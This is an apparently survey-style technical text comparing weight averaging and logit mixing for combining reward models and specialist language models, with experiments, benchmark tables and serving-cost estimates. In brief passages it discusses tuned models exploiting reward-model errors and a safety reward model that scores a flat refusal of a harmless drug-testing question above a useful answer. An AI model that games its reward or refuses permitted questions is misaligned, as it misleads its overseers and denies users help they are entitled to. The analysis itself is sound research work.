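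Probability averaging had the lower calibration error at convergence, but logit mixing did after 60 epochs. This may be because probability averaging reduces confidence more, as in the example with answers A and B. That helps when networks are very overconfident, but it can reduce confidence too much when they are not.

### Weight-averaged reward models

A reward model learns from recorded preferences, and many of those records are wrong or inconsistent. People who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward model learns errors from such records, and tuning a language model can exploit those errors, so developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead. *Rewarded soups*, an earlier study also led by Ramé, averages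 the weights of the tuned language models.

The researchers trained reward models to rank summaries of Reddit posts, using preferences from a larger language model rather than people. The reward models shared their pre-training but differed in data order, learning rate and dropout (the share of neurons switched off at random during training). With the original labels, averaging two models' weights gave almost the same accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar language models as averaging their scores, as the Taylor argument predicts for models whose weights are close.

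Ramé and colleagues expected the methods to differ when some labels were wrong, and supported this with a simplified reward model. Its first layer detects features of a summary, and its second layer sets how much each feature counts towards the score. In each training run, the model either learns a given feature fully, in both layers, or ignores it. A run learns the feature with probability p.

If a share p of many runs uses a feature, averaging their scores gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging their weights gives both the feature's detector and its entry in the second layer a strength of p. The score depends on the product of the two, so the feature's strength is p². In a network with L layers, it would be p to the power L.

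Suppose nine runs in ten learn that a good summary mentions the main point of the post, while one in ten learns a quirk that fits a few mislabelled examples. Averaging the runs' scores makes the useful feature nine times as strong as the quirk, and averaging their weights makes it 81 times as strong. This advantage assumes that runs memorise label errors in different ways. Weight averaging also suppresses useful features that few runs learn.

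The two-parameter network from the earlier section shows the same effect. If one run has parameters (1, 1) and the other has (0, 0), their outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 0. Averaging the outputs gives 0.5, while averaging the parameters gives 0.25.

### The corrupted-label experiment

To test the argument, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. They then trained pairs of reward models and compared the two ways of combining them. The accuracies below are approximate and come from the chart for one pair.

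| Examples | Accuracy in one pair | Weight averaging compared with score averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples with swapped labels | 45–49% | Much lower |
| Training examples with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| New examples of the same kind | 77–78% | Similar or higher |
| Summaries from unfamiliar models | 71–72% | Higher |

Low accuracy in the first row is good because those labels are false. The pattern therefore supports the claim that weight averaging memorises less and generalises better.

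But the effect is modest. A reward model that learned the general pattern and memorised nothing would be right about 77% of the time, as on new examples, so it would agree with only about 23% of the swapped labels. Models from both methods agreed with nearly half. Across all the pairs, weight averaging lowered this agreement by up to about six points, so most of the memorisation remained. Its advantage on unfamiliar summaries was at most about two points.

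### What the 79.4% win rate compares

The study's most quoted result is a 79.4% win rate for a language model tuned for 3,500 steps with the weight average of six reward models, against one tuned for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The judge was the same larger language model that had supplied the training preferences. The win rate therefore measures the benefit of combining reward models over using one, and doesn't compare weight averaging with score averaging.

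Ramé and colleagues scored the tuned language models with a separate, larger reward model. Language models tuned with the weight average of two reward models scored higher than those tuned with the average of the same two models' scores, and the score-averaged version began exploiting errors earlier. Weight averages of six models did better still, but the researchers limited score averaging to two models because of the computation it requires. The larger gap at six therefore combines the effect of the method with the effect of using more models, so the two-model results are the relevant ones for comparing the methods.

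Later work has mostly examined weaknesses that the two methods may share. Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model prefers longer summaries, the average probably will too. In their simplified model, such a feature has p = 1, so squaring it changes nothing. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a case of this kind and found that a weight-averaged reward model preserved a bias present throughout the preference labels. The share of biased replies reached 100%, compared with at most 59% and 67% for two other robust designs, which also improved reply quality less. The test did not include score averaging, but the same argument suggests that score averaging would also have kept the bias.

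*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compared a new tuning method with weight-averaged reward models and three kinds of score ensemble, and reports that the new method outperformed them all. It suggests that both kinds of reward model may still respond to misleading features. This casts doubt on relying on either method alone, but the paper did not repeat the corrupted-label experiment.

Score ensembles can also use the lowest score or take the models' uncertainty into account, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Weight averaging allows neither, because both need a separate score from each model and a merged model produces only one. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they cite earlier work in which a simple average often did about as well as the more complex rules.

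### When disagreement is intended

In all these comparisons, disagreement between models is a sign of error. But a model specialised for helpfulness and one specialised for harmlessness disagree partly because their developer trained them to, so the argument for weight averaging with noisy labels can count against averaging these specialists.

Suppose only the harmless specialist has learned to recognise a disguised request for poison. In the simplified two-layer model, output mixing scales this feature by the harmless specialist's coefficient, a, while weight averaging scales it by a². At a = 0.25, the feature keeps 25% of its strength under output mixing and about 6% under weight averaging. Weight averaging weakens a deliberate safety behaviour as much as a memorised error, because each appears in only one model. The same squared coefficients appear in Shi and colleagues' counterexample,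 where merging could not reach the best model.

This loss is much smaller if tuning only strengthens a feature that the reference model already has. Suppose the harmless specialist raises both parameters of the two-parameter network from 1 to 1.1, and the helpful specialist leaves them at 1. Their outputs are 1.21 and 1. Mixing the outputs equally gives 1.105, and merging the parameters equally gives 1.1025, so merging raises the output about 98% as much as mixing does. Fine-tuned specialists may be closer to this case, since tuning usually changes the parameters only modestly, but the classifier and reward-model experiments do not test this.

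Wortsman and colleagues come closest to combining different specialists. They took CLIP models tuned on six separate image collections, such as food, cars and textures, and averaged their weights with those of the original CLIP. This raised accuracy on a seventh collection by 6.4 percentage points, so averaging models trained for different tasks can help. However, this result does not show how much of each specialist's own skill survived, and the tasks did not require opposite answers to the same question.

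The classifier results apply most directly to questions on which the specialists should agree. For example, the correct dose of a medicine is the same whether the caller reaches the helpful or the harmless specialist, and combining the two may cancel errors that each learned in training. If the company uses the model's confidence to decide when to refer a caller to a pharmacist, it should measure the merged model's calibration separately, even if it has already found logit mixing to be well calibrated.

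Calibration is less clearly defined for risky requests. A model that gives "Sure" and "Sorry" equal probability may reflect the balance the user asked for rather than uncertainty about a fact, and there is no correct frequency to compare it with. Greedy selection also needs adapting, because adding a model to the average may improve helpfulness while reducing harmlessness. The developer must first combine the two scores according to the target preference or set a minimum for one of them.

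Weight-averaged reward models remain useful for specialists if the averaging is done separately for each objective. The company could train several harmlessness reward models, average their weights to reduce the effect of label noise, and use the result to tune the harmless specialist. It could do the same for helpfulness and then combine the two specialists by either method. The reward models being averaged would then be meant to agree, as in the corrupted-label experiment.

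## Measured trade-offs in language and image models

In several tests, averaging the weights of models tuned for different rewards worked almost as well as retraining. Comparisons with logit mixing disagree. The researchers who proposed multi-objective decoding found logit mixing better on most tasks, while two later studies found almost no difference between the methods. A third reports a large lead for weight averaging, but an inconsistency in its figures makes that result unreliable.

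### Rewarded soups and retraining

Rame and colleagues ran their language experiments on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each task, they used reinforcement learning with adapters to train one specialist per reward model. They averaged the specialists' weights with coefficients from 0 to 1, scored the averaged models on test prompts and compared them with retrained models.

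Language models were retrained for a full range of balances between two reward models, one favouring complete summaries and the other factually accurate ones. The two tasks were summarising Reuters news articles and summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Summaries of | Weight averaging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
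| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The area for weight averaging is 8% larger than for retraining on news articles and about 1% smaller on Reddit posts. Two training runs therefore nearly reproduced a curve that requires a separate run for each point with retraining. The averaged models also scored above the straight line between the specialists, which is the minimum for a useful combination.

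The other language tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For these, the researchers retrained only for equal preferences, and the curve for weight averaging passed through the retrained model's result. But the reward models for these tasks all scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training. The tests therefore provide less evidence about conflicts such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness.

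Rame and colleagues also tuned a model that writes captions for photographs. Its rewards were five standard scores that compare a caption with captions written by people. A short, precise caption tends to raise BLEU and lower ROUGE, so these two scores can conflict. On BLEU1 (which counts matching single words) and ROUGE, weight averaging and retraining again gave similar curves. An equal average of all five specialists covered the largest area on a radar chart of the five scores. That area is a rough summary, because it changes with the order of the axes.

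### The multi-objective decoding experiments

Shi and colleagues compared logit mixing with both weight averaging and retraining. Their first two experiments used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and the third used variants of DPO.

| Task | Reference model | Objectives | Result for logit mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Quality, faithfulness | Generally above weight averaging and retraining |
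| Acting as an assistant | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Above weight averaging for every pair, but below retraining for harmlessness and humour |
| Answering safely | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Better replies, safer replies | Generally above weight averaging, slightly below retraining |

The summarising experiments varied the coefficients in steps of 0.1. The safety experiments repeated the comparison for specialists trained under four penalties, using the matching formula for each. Retraining was available only for the usual KL penalty, because the retraining method, MODPO, does not work with the others.

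The paper's best-known result is that, on the assistant task with all three objectives and equal coefficients, logit mixing earned 12.8% more reward overall than weight averaging. Such percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If weight averaging scored 1.000 and logit mixing scored 1.128, adding 9 to every score would not change the ranking of replies, but it would reduce the gain from 12.8% to about 1.3%.

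### Combining three Tülu models

The fourth experiment combined three existing models of different sizes, which specialised in coding, safety and general answer quality. The table lists their coefficients in that order. All scores are percentages, and higher is better except for toxic output.

| Model or coefficients | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
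| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues report that, compared with the coding model, the last mix cut toxic output to nearly zero and improved the other three scores by 7.9% to 33.3%. The coding model was the weakest of the three source models at mathematics. Compared with the best source model on each benchmark, the mix was 7% better at reasoning and 8% better at coding, but 11% worse at mathematics, and the safety model already produced no toxic output. A developer whose main concern is coding would still gain by using the mix instead of the coding model.

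With nearly equal coefficients, the mix had the best reasoning score in the table but solved only 21.95% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three source models. A mix can therefore perform better or worse than all of its specialists. The coding score may be low because the models tend to write the same program in different ways, so mixing their outputs token by token can combine parts that do not fit together.

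The coding scores are imprecise, however. HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, has 164 problems, and the three mixed scores match 36, 58 and 74 correct solutions. By these counts, the nearly equal mix solved about seven fewer problems than the safety model, which could be chance, and about 32 fewer than the coding model, which is too large a gap to be chance. The best mix beat the coding model by only about six problems. Shi and colleagues tried just these three settings and did not choose them carefully, so a search might find better ones.

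### Later studies that ran both methods

Three later papers used weight averaging and logit mixing as baselines for new methods, and none of the researchers had an obvious interest in which baseline won. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Evolutionary Soups* tested both baselines on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5 at the same size.

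The studies used different measures. Hypervolume is the area or volume between a trade-off curve and a fixed poor result. Linear utility is the sum of the rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its target preference. The harmonic mean in *Swiss-Knife* combines a language-model judge's scores for quality, safety and honesty, and drops sharply if any one is low. Higher is better for all three.

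| Study | Objectives | Measure | Weight averaging | Logit mixing | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Hypervolume | 1.06 | 1.08 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Helpfulness, humour | Hypervolume | 1.12 | 1.09 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Summary faithfulness, human preference | Hypervolume | 0.61 | 0.62 | – |
| *Evolutionary Soups* | Helpfulness, safety | Linear utility | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
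| *Evolutionary Soups* | Summary quality, faithfulness, similarity to source | Linear utility | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.659 |
| *Evolutionary Soups* | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | Linear utility | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.746 |
| Karmakar and colleagues | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Harmonic mean | 0.708 | 0.474 | – |

The two methods differ by less than 3% in the first six rows, with logit mixing ahead in four and weight averaging in two. The Taylor argument predicts near ties when the specialists stay close to the reference model, and the specialists in *Evolutionary Soups* were adapters trained under a KL penalty. Xie and colleagues found a larger difference when they measured reward weighted by the target preference. On helpfulness and harmlessness, logit mixing scored 1.83 and weight averaging 1.70.

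### What an average can hide

The linear utilities in the table are averages over 11 or 21 target preferences, and the two methods can differ more at a particular preference. On the helpfulness and safety task, for a user who cares equally about both, the merged model scored 0.517 and the logit mix scored 0.463. The logit mix did worse than either specialist alone. Each specialist scored at least 0.96 on its own objective and could not score below zero on the other, so its average for this user was at least 0.48.

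The logit mix gave more even results. Its rewards on the two objectives were about 0.42 and 0.51, while the merged model's weaker reward averaged about 0.31. A user who judges a model by its worse objective would therefore prefer the logit mix. When the target preference was 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, the mix also had a linear utility 0.04 higher. These differences are uncertain because the logit-mixing results come from a single training run.

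When the target preference puts all the weight on safety, retraining is the same task as training the safety specialist, so the two should score about the same. In *Evolutionary Soups*, however, the safety specialist scored 0.96 and the retrained model 0.65. That training run probably went wrong, so the low average for retraining on this task is weak evidence of what retraining can achieve. Retraining showed no such failure on the three-objective assistant task, where it beat both combinations by about 0.045.

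### The largest reported gap

Karmakar and colleagues report by far the largest difference between the two methods, with weight averaging scoring 0.708 and logit mixing 0.474. The logit mix refused 66.6% of the prompts, which gave it a high safety score but low scores for quality and honesty.

The gap cannot come entirely from how the methods combine models. When one specialist has a coefficient of one, both methods run only that specialist, so their scores should match.

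| All preference on | Weight averaging | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Honesty | 0.720 | 0.458 |
| Harmlessness | 0.543 | 0.473 |

The scores differ at all three endpoints, by up to 0.26. The two methods may have been run with different decoding settings or prompt formats, or one implementation may have a bug. In *Evolutionary Soups*, by contrast, the corresponding scores on the helpfulness and safety task agree to within 0.001.

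It is fairer to compare each method in *Swiss-Knife* with its own specialists. The equal weight average scored 0.763, higher than any of its three specialists, while the equal logit mix scored 0.446, slightly below all three of its own. This pattern favours weight averaging, but whatever lowered the scores of the logit mix's specialists may also have affected the mix. The model averaged 0.750 before specialist tuning, so by this measure a developer would have gained little from the specialists with either method.

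### Retraining at equal preferences

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared weight averaging with retraining at equal preferences. The table gives their results for an assistant tuned from LLaMA-7B.

| Experiment | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives | Retraining | 0.31 | 0.76 | – |
| Two objectives | Weight averaging | −0.11 | 0.93 | – |
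| Three objectives | Retraining | 0.31 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Three objectives | Weight averaging | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

With two objectives, the retrained model has the higher total, 1.07 against 0.82. With three, weight averaging has the higher total, 1.07 against 0.72, entirely because of the difference in humour scores. But the retrained model's harmlessness and helpfulness scores are identical in the two experiments, which suggests that both used the same model. If that model was trained on only two rewards, its poor humour score is not evidence against retraining. Scores are repeated in the same way in the summarising results, so only the two-objective comparisons are reliable, and retraining has the higher total in both.

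### Better ingredients for merging

Xie and colleagues argue that weight averaging falls short partly because each specialist trains on one reward and ignores the others. They illustrate this with a model that has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialist for r₁ is at (1, 1) and the specialist for r₂ is at (3, −1), so their equal average is (2, 0). The best model for a user who cares equally about both rewards is at (2, −0.6). It lies nearer to the second specialist because r₂ penalizes errors in y four times as much as r₁ does. The weight average's reward is therefore 0.9 lower than the best model's.

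Now suppose one model trains on 60% of r₁ and 40% of r₂, and another trains on the reverse. They end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their equal average is about (2, −0.58), and its reward is only 0.0006 below that of the best model. The two models lie on either side of the best model and much closer to it than before, so a straight line between them passes near it.

The Bone Soup method applies this idea to language models as follows.

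1. For each objective, train an ingredient model on all the rewards. Its main reward gets a share β and the others split the rest equally.
2. Choose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running 20% of the training for each value and comparing hypervolumes.
3. For a given target preference, find the coefficients that make the ingredients' reward shares add up to that preference.
4. Average the ingredients' weights with these coefficients.
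5. Move the result further away from the model used at the start of training, by a distance chosen on validation data.

With two objectives and β = 0.8, a target preference of 0.65 and 0.35 requires coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. A preference for the first objective alone requires coefficients of about 1.33 and −0.33. Preferences that strongly favor one objective therefore require extrapolating beyond the ingredient models, where weight averaging is less reliable.

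On the assistant tasks, Bone Soup reached a hypervolume of 1.24 for both pairs of objectives, while the two baselines scored between 1.06 and 1.12. On the summarising task, it reached 1.12, compared with about 0.6 for both baselines. It also beat ordinary weight averaging on long-form question answering with T5-large, a smaller text model. Bone Soup also did better than ordinary weight averaging when GPT-4 judged answers for factuality and relevance.

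Part of this lead may come from step 5. Moving further from the starting model has a similar effect to weakening the KL penalty, as decoding-time realignment does with λ above one. This can raise reward scores without improving the balance between objectives. Xie and colleagues ran each baseline with its published settings, so weight averaging and logit mixing probably did not get the same adjustment.

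The result also does not show that merging is better than mixing, because Bone Soup changes the ingredients too. A direct test would mix the logits of the same ingredients. In theory, logit mixing should gain nothing from these ingredients, because if every model is optimal for its own combination of rewards, mixing them with the coefficients from step 3 gives exactly the same model as mixing ordinary specialists with the target preference. Weight averaging can gain because its error depends on how far apart the models are, so Bone Soup may reduce a weakness that logit mixing does not have.

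Xie and colleagues also compared these methods with retraining on question answering. Retraining had hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, compared with 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17 for ordinary weight averaging. But each retrained curve had only two or three points, while the others had about ten, and a curve with few points covers less area even if every point is good. In a test with all three objectives, the retrained models dominated ordinary weight averaging, and Bone Soup dominated the retrained models.

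### How the reference point affects hypervolume

*UniARM* (2026) explains that hypervolume rewards both good results and wide coverage of the possible balances. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, the poor result from which the area is measured. *APEX* (2026) warns that the choice of reference point affects how to interpret the hypervolume.

Changing the reference point can reverse the ranking of P and Q, the invented methods from the first section. With a reference point of zero on both objectives, P covers an area of 64 and Q covers 63. If the company requires a harmlessness score of at least 6 and moves the reference point to match, P covers 15 and Q covers 17, even though the models are the same.

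*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sets the reference point for hypervolume slightly below the worst score that any method in the comparison reaches on each objective. Adding one very poor method can therefore change the hypervolumes of all the others. Hypervolumes should be compared only within a single experiment, and readers should also check the curves at the balances between objectives that matter for their intended use. Whether a larger value is better can also differ between papers, since Rame and colleagues measure the area on the other side of the curve.

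### Who does the scoring

Most of these experiments score replies with the same reward models used to train the specialists, so a method that exploits those models' mistakes will look better than it is.

In an example from *Evolutionary Soups*, a model was asked about drug testing at different settings of the paper's method. One setting gave a useful factual answer, which the safety model scored at 0.69. Another gave a flat refusal, which scored 0.81. A separate language model judged both replies completely harmless and rated the refusal at only 0.10 for helpfulness. A method could therefore raise its safety score by refusing harmless questions, which is the fault the medicine company wants to avoid.

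Two of Shi and colleagues' experiments are less exposed to this problem. Their safety specialists were trained on pairs of replies and scored by separate reward models. The Tülu experiment used benchmarks with their own measures of success, but it had no weight-averaging baseline. Karmakar and colleagues used an independent judge throughout, which is an advantage of their study despite the mismatch at the ends.

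Human judgement would be a better test still. Xie and colleagues list the lack of a human evaluation among their limitations, as does *Evolutionary Soups*. Language-model judges are a partial substitute, but they have their own biases. Karmakar and colleagues note that their judge gave consistent verdicts less often on subjective quality than on safety.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

*Evolutionary Soups* and the main version of multi-objective decoding both used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Many deployed systems sample tokens instead, and changing the coefficients can affect sampled and greedy outputs differently.

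Suppose the helpful specialist gives "Sure" a logit 2 higher than "Sorry", and the harmless specialist gives "Sorry" a logit 2 higher than "Sure". Greedy decoding from the mixed logits always starts with "Sure" when the harmless specialist's coefficient is 0.49, and always starts with "Sorry" when it is 0.51. Sampling starts with "Sure" about 51% of the time at 0.49 and 49% of the time at 0.51. Under greedy decoding, each prompt switches at a different coefficient, so averages over many prompts change gradually, but an individual user would still notice the switch.

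Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small differences between two models. A company that plans to sample replies should therefore look for results obtained with sampling, or run its own test with the settings it will use.

### Distance from the reference model

A method can get a higher reward just by moving further from the reference model, so a fair comparison uses models at the same KL divergence from it.

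Sampling makes this measurable for both methods:

1. Draw replies to the same prompts from the merged model and from the token-by-token logit mix.
2. For each reply, add up the log-probabilities that the method gave its tokens, and subtract the total that the reference model gives them.
3. Average the differences over all of a method's replies to estimate its KL divergence.
4. Repeat this for several strengths of departure from the reference model, and compare rewards where the divergences are equal.

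Neither the original multi-objective decoding experiments nor the three later studies that ran both methods measured KL divergence. The published results therefore do not show how much of any difference in reward comes from a better compromise between objectives and how much from a larger departure from the reference model.

### Repeated training runs

Training the same specialist twice gives somewhat different models, so a small difference between two methods may be due to chance. *Evolutionary Soups* averaged results over three training runs for weight averaging but used one for logit mixing and retraining. On the helpfulness and safety task, the standard deviation between runs of its own method was 0.0011. The gap between weight averaging and logit mixing on that task was 0.0015, too small to show which method is better.

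Testing more prompts does not solve this problem. Karmakar and colleagues collected about 840 judged replies for each method and report extremely small p-values. These show that the difference is unlikely to result from the choice of prompts, but they don't show whether new training runs or a corrected baseline would give the same result.

Differences between implementations can matter even more than differences between runs. Rewards-in-Context trains a model to follow reward scores written into its prompt. In *Preference Orchestrator*, the full version of this method beat weight averaging on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. In *Evolutionary Soups*, the method did worse than weight averaging on the same three objectives, with a mean linear utility of 0.671 compared with 0.701. If the ranking of two methods can reverse between papers, a lead of 2% or 3% in one paper is a weak reason to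 choose one over the other.

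## Memory, computation and ways to reduce them

Running three specialists side by side takes about three times the memory and computation of running one merged model. Adapters remove most of the extra parameter memory but not the extra computation. The specialists can be more efficient when users want different balances between objectives, because the same specialists can provide every balance, while a merged model provides only one.

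### Three specialists of 8 billion parameters

Suppose the medicine company adds a third specialist, tuned for plain language. Each specialist has 8 billion parameters and stores each one in two bytes, so it takes 16 GB. A merged model also takes 16 GB, but output mixing needs all three specialists in memory, which takes 48 GB.

Each model also needs memory for the conversation. For every token, each attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If the model has 32 layers and each stores 2,048 numbers per token, a common design at this size, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 1.05 GB. The three specialists compute different keys and values from the same text, so output mixing needs three caches, or 3.15 GB.

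Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The merged model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token and the three specialists together need about 48 billion, plus some for attention to earlier text.

When few people are using the system, the time per token depends mainly on how fast the processor can read the parameters and the cache from memory. At 2,000 GB per second, the merged model takes at least 8.5 milliseconds per token, and three specialists run one after another take at least 25.6. A 500-token reply then takes about 4 seconds with the merged model and 13 seconds with the specialists. Running the specialists in parallel on three processors brings the time back to about 4 seconds, plus the time to exchange logits, but doesn't reduce the total processor time.

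### Adapters on a shared base

An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 on every large matrix of such a model has about 42 million parameters, or 0.08 GB. The base model and three adapters take up 16.25 GB, compared with 48 GB for three full models. Shi and colleagues suggest using adapters for multi-objective decoding, along with spreading the models over several machines.

Each specialist still needs its own pass through the network and its own cache, because an adapter changes the model's internal representation of the text from the first layer it modifies. But the processor can run the three passes as a batch, reading the shared base weights once and applying them to all three representations. This adds little delay when the processor is lightly used, because it has spare computing capacity.

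| | One merged model | Three full specialists | Three adapters, outputs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16 GB | 48 GB | 16.25 GB |
| Cache per conversation | 1.05 GB | 3.15 GB | 3.15 GB |
| Operations per token | 16 billion | 48 billion | 48 billion |
| Shortest time per token, one user | 8.5 ms | 25.6 ms | 9.7 ms |
| Conversations that fit in 80 GB | 61 | 10 | 20 |

With one user, mixing the adapters' outputs takes only 14% longer than running the merged model. On a busy server, the caches matter more, and the same processor can hold only a third as many conversations with mixing as with the merged model.

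### Many users with different preferences

Full merging requires a separate copy of the model for each balance of objectives. Three objectives weighted in steps of one tenth give 66 possible balances, and the copies take up 1,056 GB. Output mixing applies the coefficients only when it combines the specialist models' logits, so the same specialists can serve every user.

Whether merging or output mixing needs less memory depends on how many balances are in use at once. Suppose 16 users each have an 8,000-token conversation. Merged models need 16 GB for parameters per balance, plus 16.8 GB in total for caches. Mixing the outputs of three adapters needs 66.6 GB however many balances are in use. Merging therefore needs less memory for up to three balances and more for four or more.

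Output mixing becomes faster per token than merging at the same number of balances where it starts to use less memory, because the processor has to read all this memory once for each round of tokens. With 1,000-token conversations, the caches are smaller and output mixing uses less memory from two balances onwards. If the specialists are full models instead of adapters, merging uses less memory for up to five balances with the longer conversations.

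The company could instead build a merged model whenever a query arrives. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, warn that this becomes computationally demanding as the number of objectives grows and the balances get finer, even with adapters. They list both weight averaging and logit mixing as increasing the resources needed for inference. Papers that describe weight averaging as adding no overhead at inference are usually referring to a single balance.

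Reading three full specialists and writing the merged model moves 64 GB, which takes about 32 milliseconds if the specialists are already in the processor's memory. Serving different merged models may add more time than building them, because their users can't share a batch and the processor has to read 16 GB of parameters separately for each user.

Adapters offer a way around this. Instead of adding the adapters to the base model's matrix W, the software can keep them separate and compute

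Wh + a₁B₁(A₁h) + a₂B₂(A₂h) + a₃B₃(A₃h)

in each layer, where h is the layer's input and the coefficients belong to the user whose text it is processing. Apart from rounding, this gives the same result as merging the models by averaging the products BA. It needs one pass and one cache per user, and users with different coefficients can share a batch. The three adapters add less than 2% to the arithmetic.

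The table gives total memory and the shortest processor time per round of tokens for the 16 users. Methods that need more than 80 GB would have to divide the work among several processors.

| Method | All users want one balance | Each user wants a different balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully merged models | 33 GB, 16 ms | 273 GB, 136 ms |
| Three full specialists, outputs mixed | 98 GB, 49 ms | 98 GB, 49 ms |
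| Three adapters, outputs mixed | 67 GB, 33 ms | 67 GB, 33 ms |
| Three adapters, summed inside each layer | 33 GB, 17 ms | 33 GB, 17 ms |

If the specialists are adapters, weight averaging needs fewer resources than output mixing, however many balances users want. Output mixing can need fewer resources only when weight averaging stores fully merged copies of the model.

Gupta and colleagues train a single model with the desired importance of each objective written into its prompt, instead of combining several models. Every user therefore shares the same parameters and needs only one pass. On two tasks with PaLM 2 models, this method's trade-off curve dominated those of all the baselines except a weight average of specialists trained with the same kind of online DPO. That average reached higher scores on the individual objectives but gave worse trade-offs between them. Adding an objective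 would require training the single model further, whereas a combination of specialists needs only one more specialist.

### Proxy-tuning

Output mixing takes less memory and computation if the specialists are much smaller than the model that users want to run. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tune a small model and transfer the effect to a large one without changing the large model's parameters.

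1. Run the large untuned model, the small tuned model and the small untuned model on the same text.
2. Subtract the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's.
3. Add the difference to the large model's logits, apply softmax and choose a token.

For example, suppose the large model gives "Sure" a logit 1 higher than "Sorry". The small model favoured "Sure" by 0.5 before tuning and favours "Sorry" by 2.5 afterwards, so tuning shifted its logits by 3 towards "Sorry". Applying the same shift to the large model puts "Sorry" ahead by 2, which makes it about 88% likely if these are the only options. In the derivation behind logit mixing, the small model's logits after tuning minus those before tuning are the small specialist's implicit reward divided by β, and the large model replaces the reference model.

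Liu and colleagues applied the difference between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to larger Llama 2 models. On average, this closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and its own chat version, and 88% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Results for the largest model varied a lot between tests.

| Test of the 70-billion-parameter model | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
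|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies to instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic output (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap in arithmetic but did better than direct tuning at giving true and informative answers. It was less useful for programming. On one coding benchmark, the proxy-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 65.7%, while the small coding specialist scored 68.9% on its own, so adding the larger model lowered the score.

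The two small models add 20% to the large model's 70 billion parameters. The experiments used one specialist at a time, but the formula extends to several by adding their differences in logits, each multiplied by its coefficient. Three objectives would require the large model, three small specialists and one small untuned model, with 98 billion parameters in total. Three specialists of the large size would have 210 billion parameters, and the developer would have to train all of them.

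Proxy-tuning normally needs models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) relaxes this requirement by combining the models' predictions over bytes instead of tokens. Its proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently outperformed both the untuned model and the small tuned one.

### Reward models that guide a frozen model

An ordinary reward model scores a complete reply, so it gives poor guidance on the next token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a language model whose log-probabilities serve as token rewards. Training uses pairs of replies and raises the total log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. With one such guide per objective, the next token has a probability proportional to

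P₀ · P₁^(u₁/β) · P₂^(u₂/β),

where P₀ is the frozen base model, P₁ and P₂ are the guides, and u₁ and u₂ are the target preference. This is logit mixing with a coefficient of one for the base model.

Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any reward over whole replies, up to a constant that doesn't change how replies rank. GenARM still has the errors that token-by-token mixing introduces.

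GPT-4 compared replies to 300 prompts and preferred GenARM's 48% of the time and those of a DPO-tuned model 45% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A 7-billion-parameter guide recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave a 70-billion-parameter model.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM's trade-off curve was better than that of rewarded soups and similar to that of retraining. The comparison with soups was not quite equal, because the soups' coefficients added up to one, while GenARM's coefficient for harmlessness could be as high as five. GenARM could therefore move further from the base model, which may account for some of its advantage over soups.

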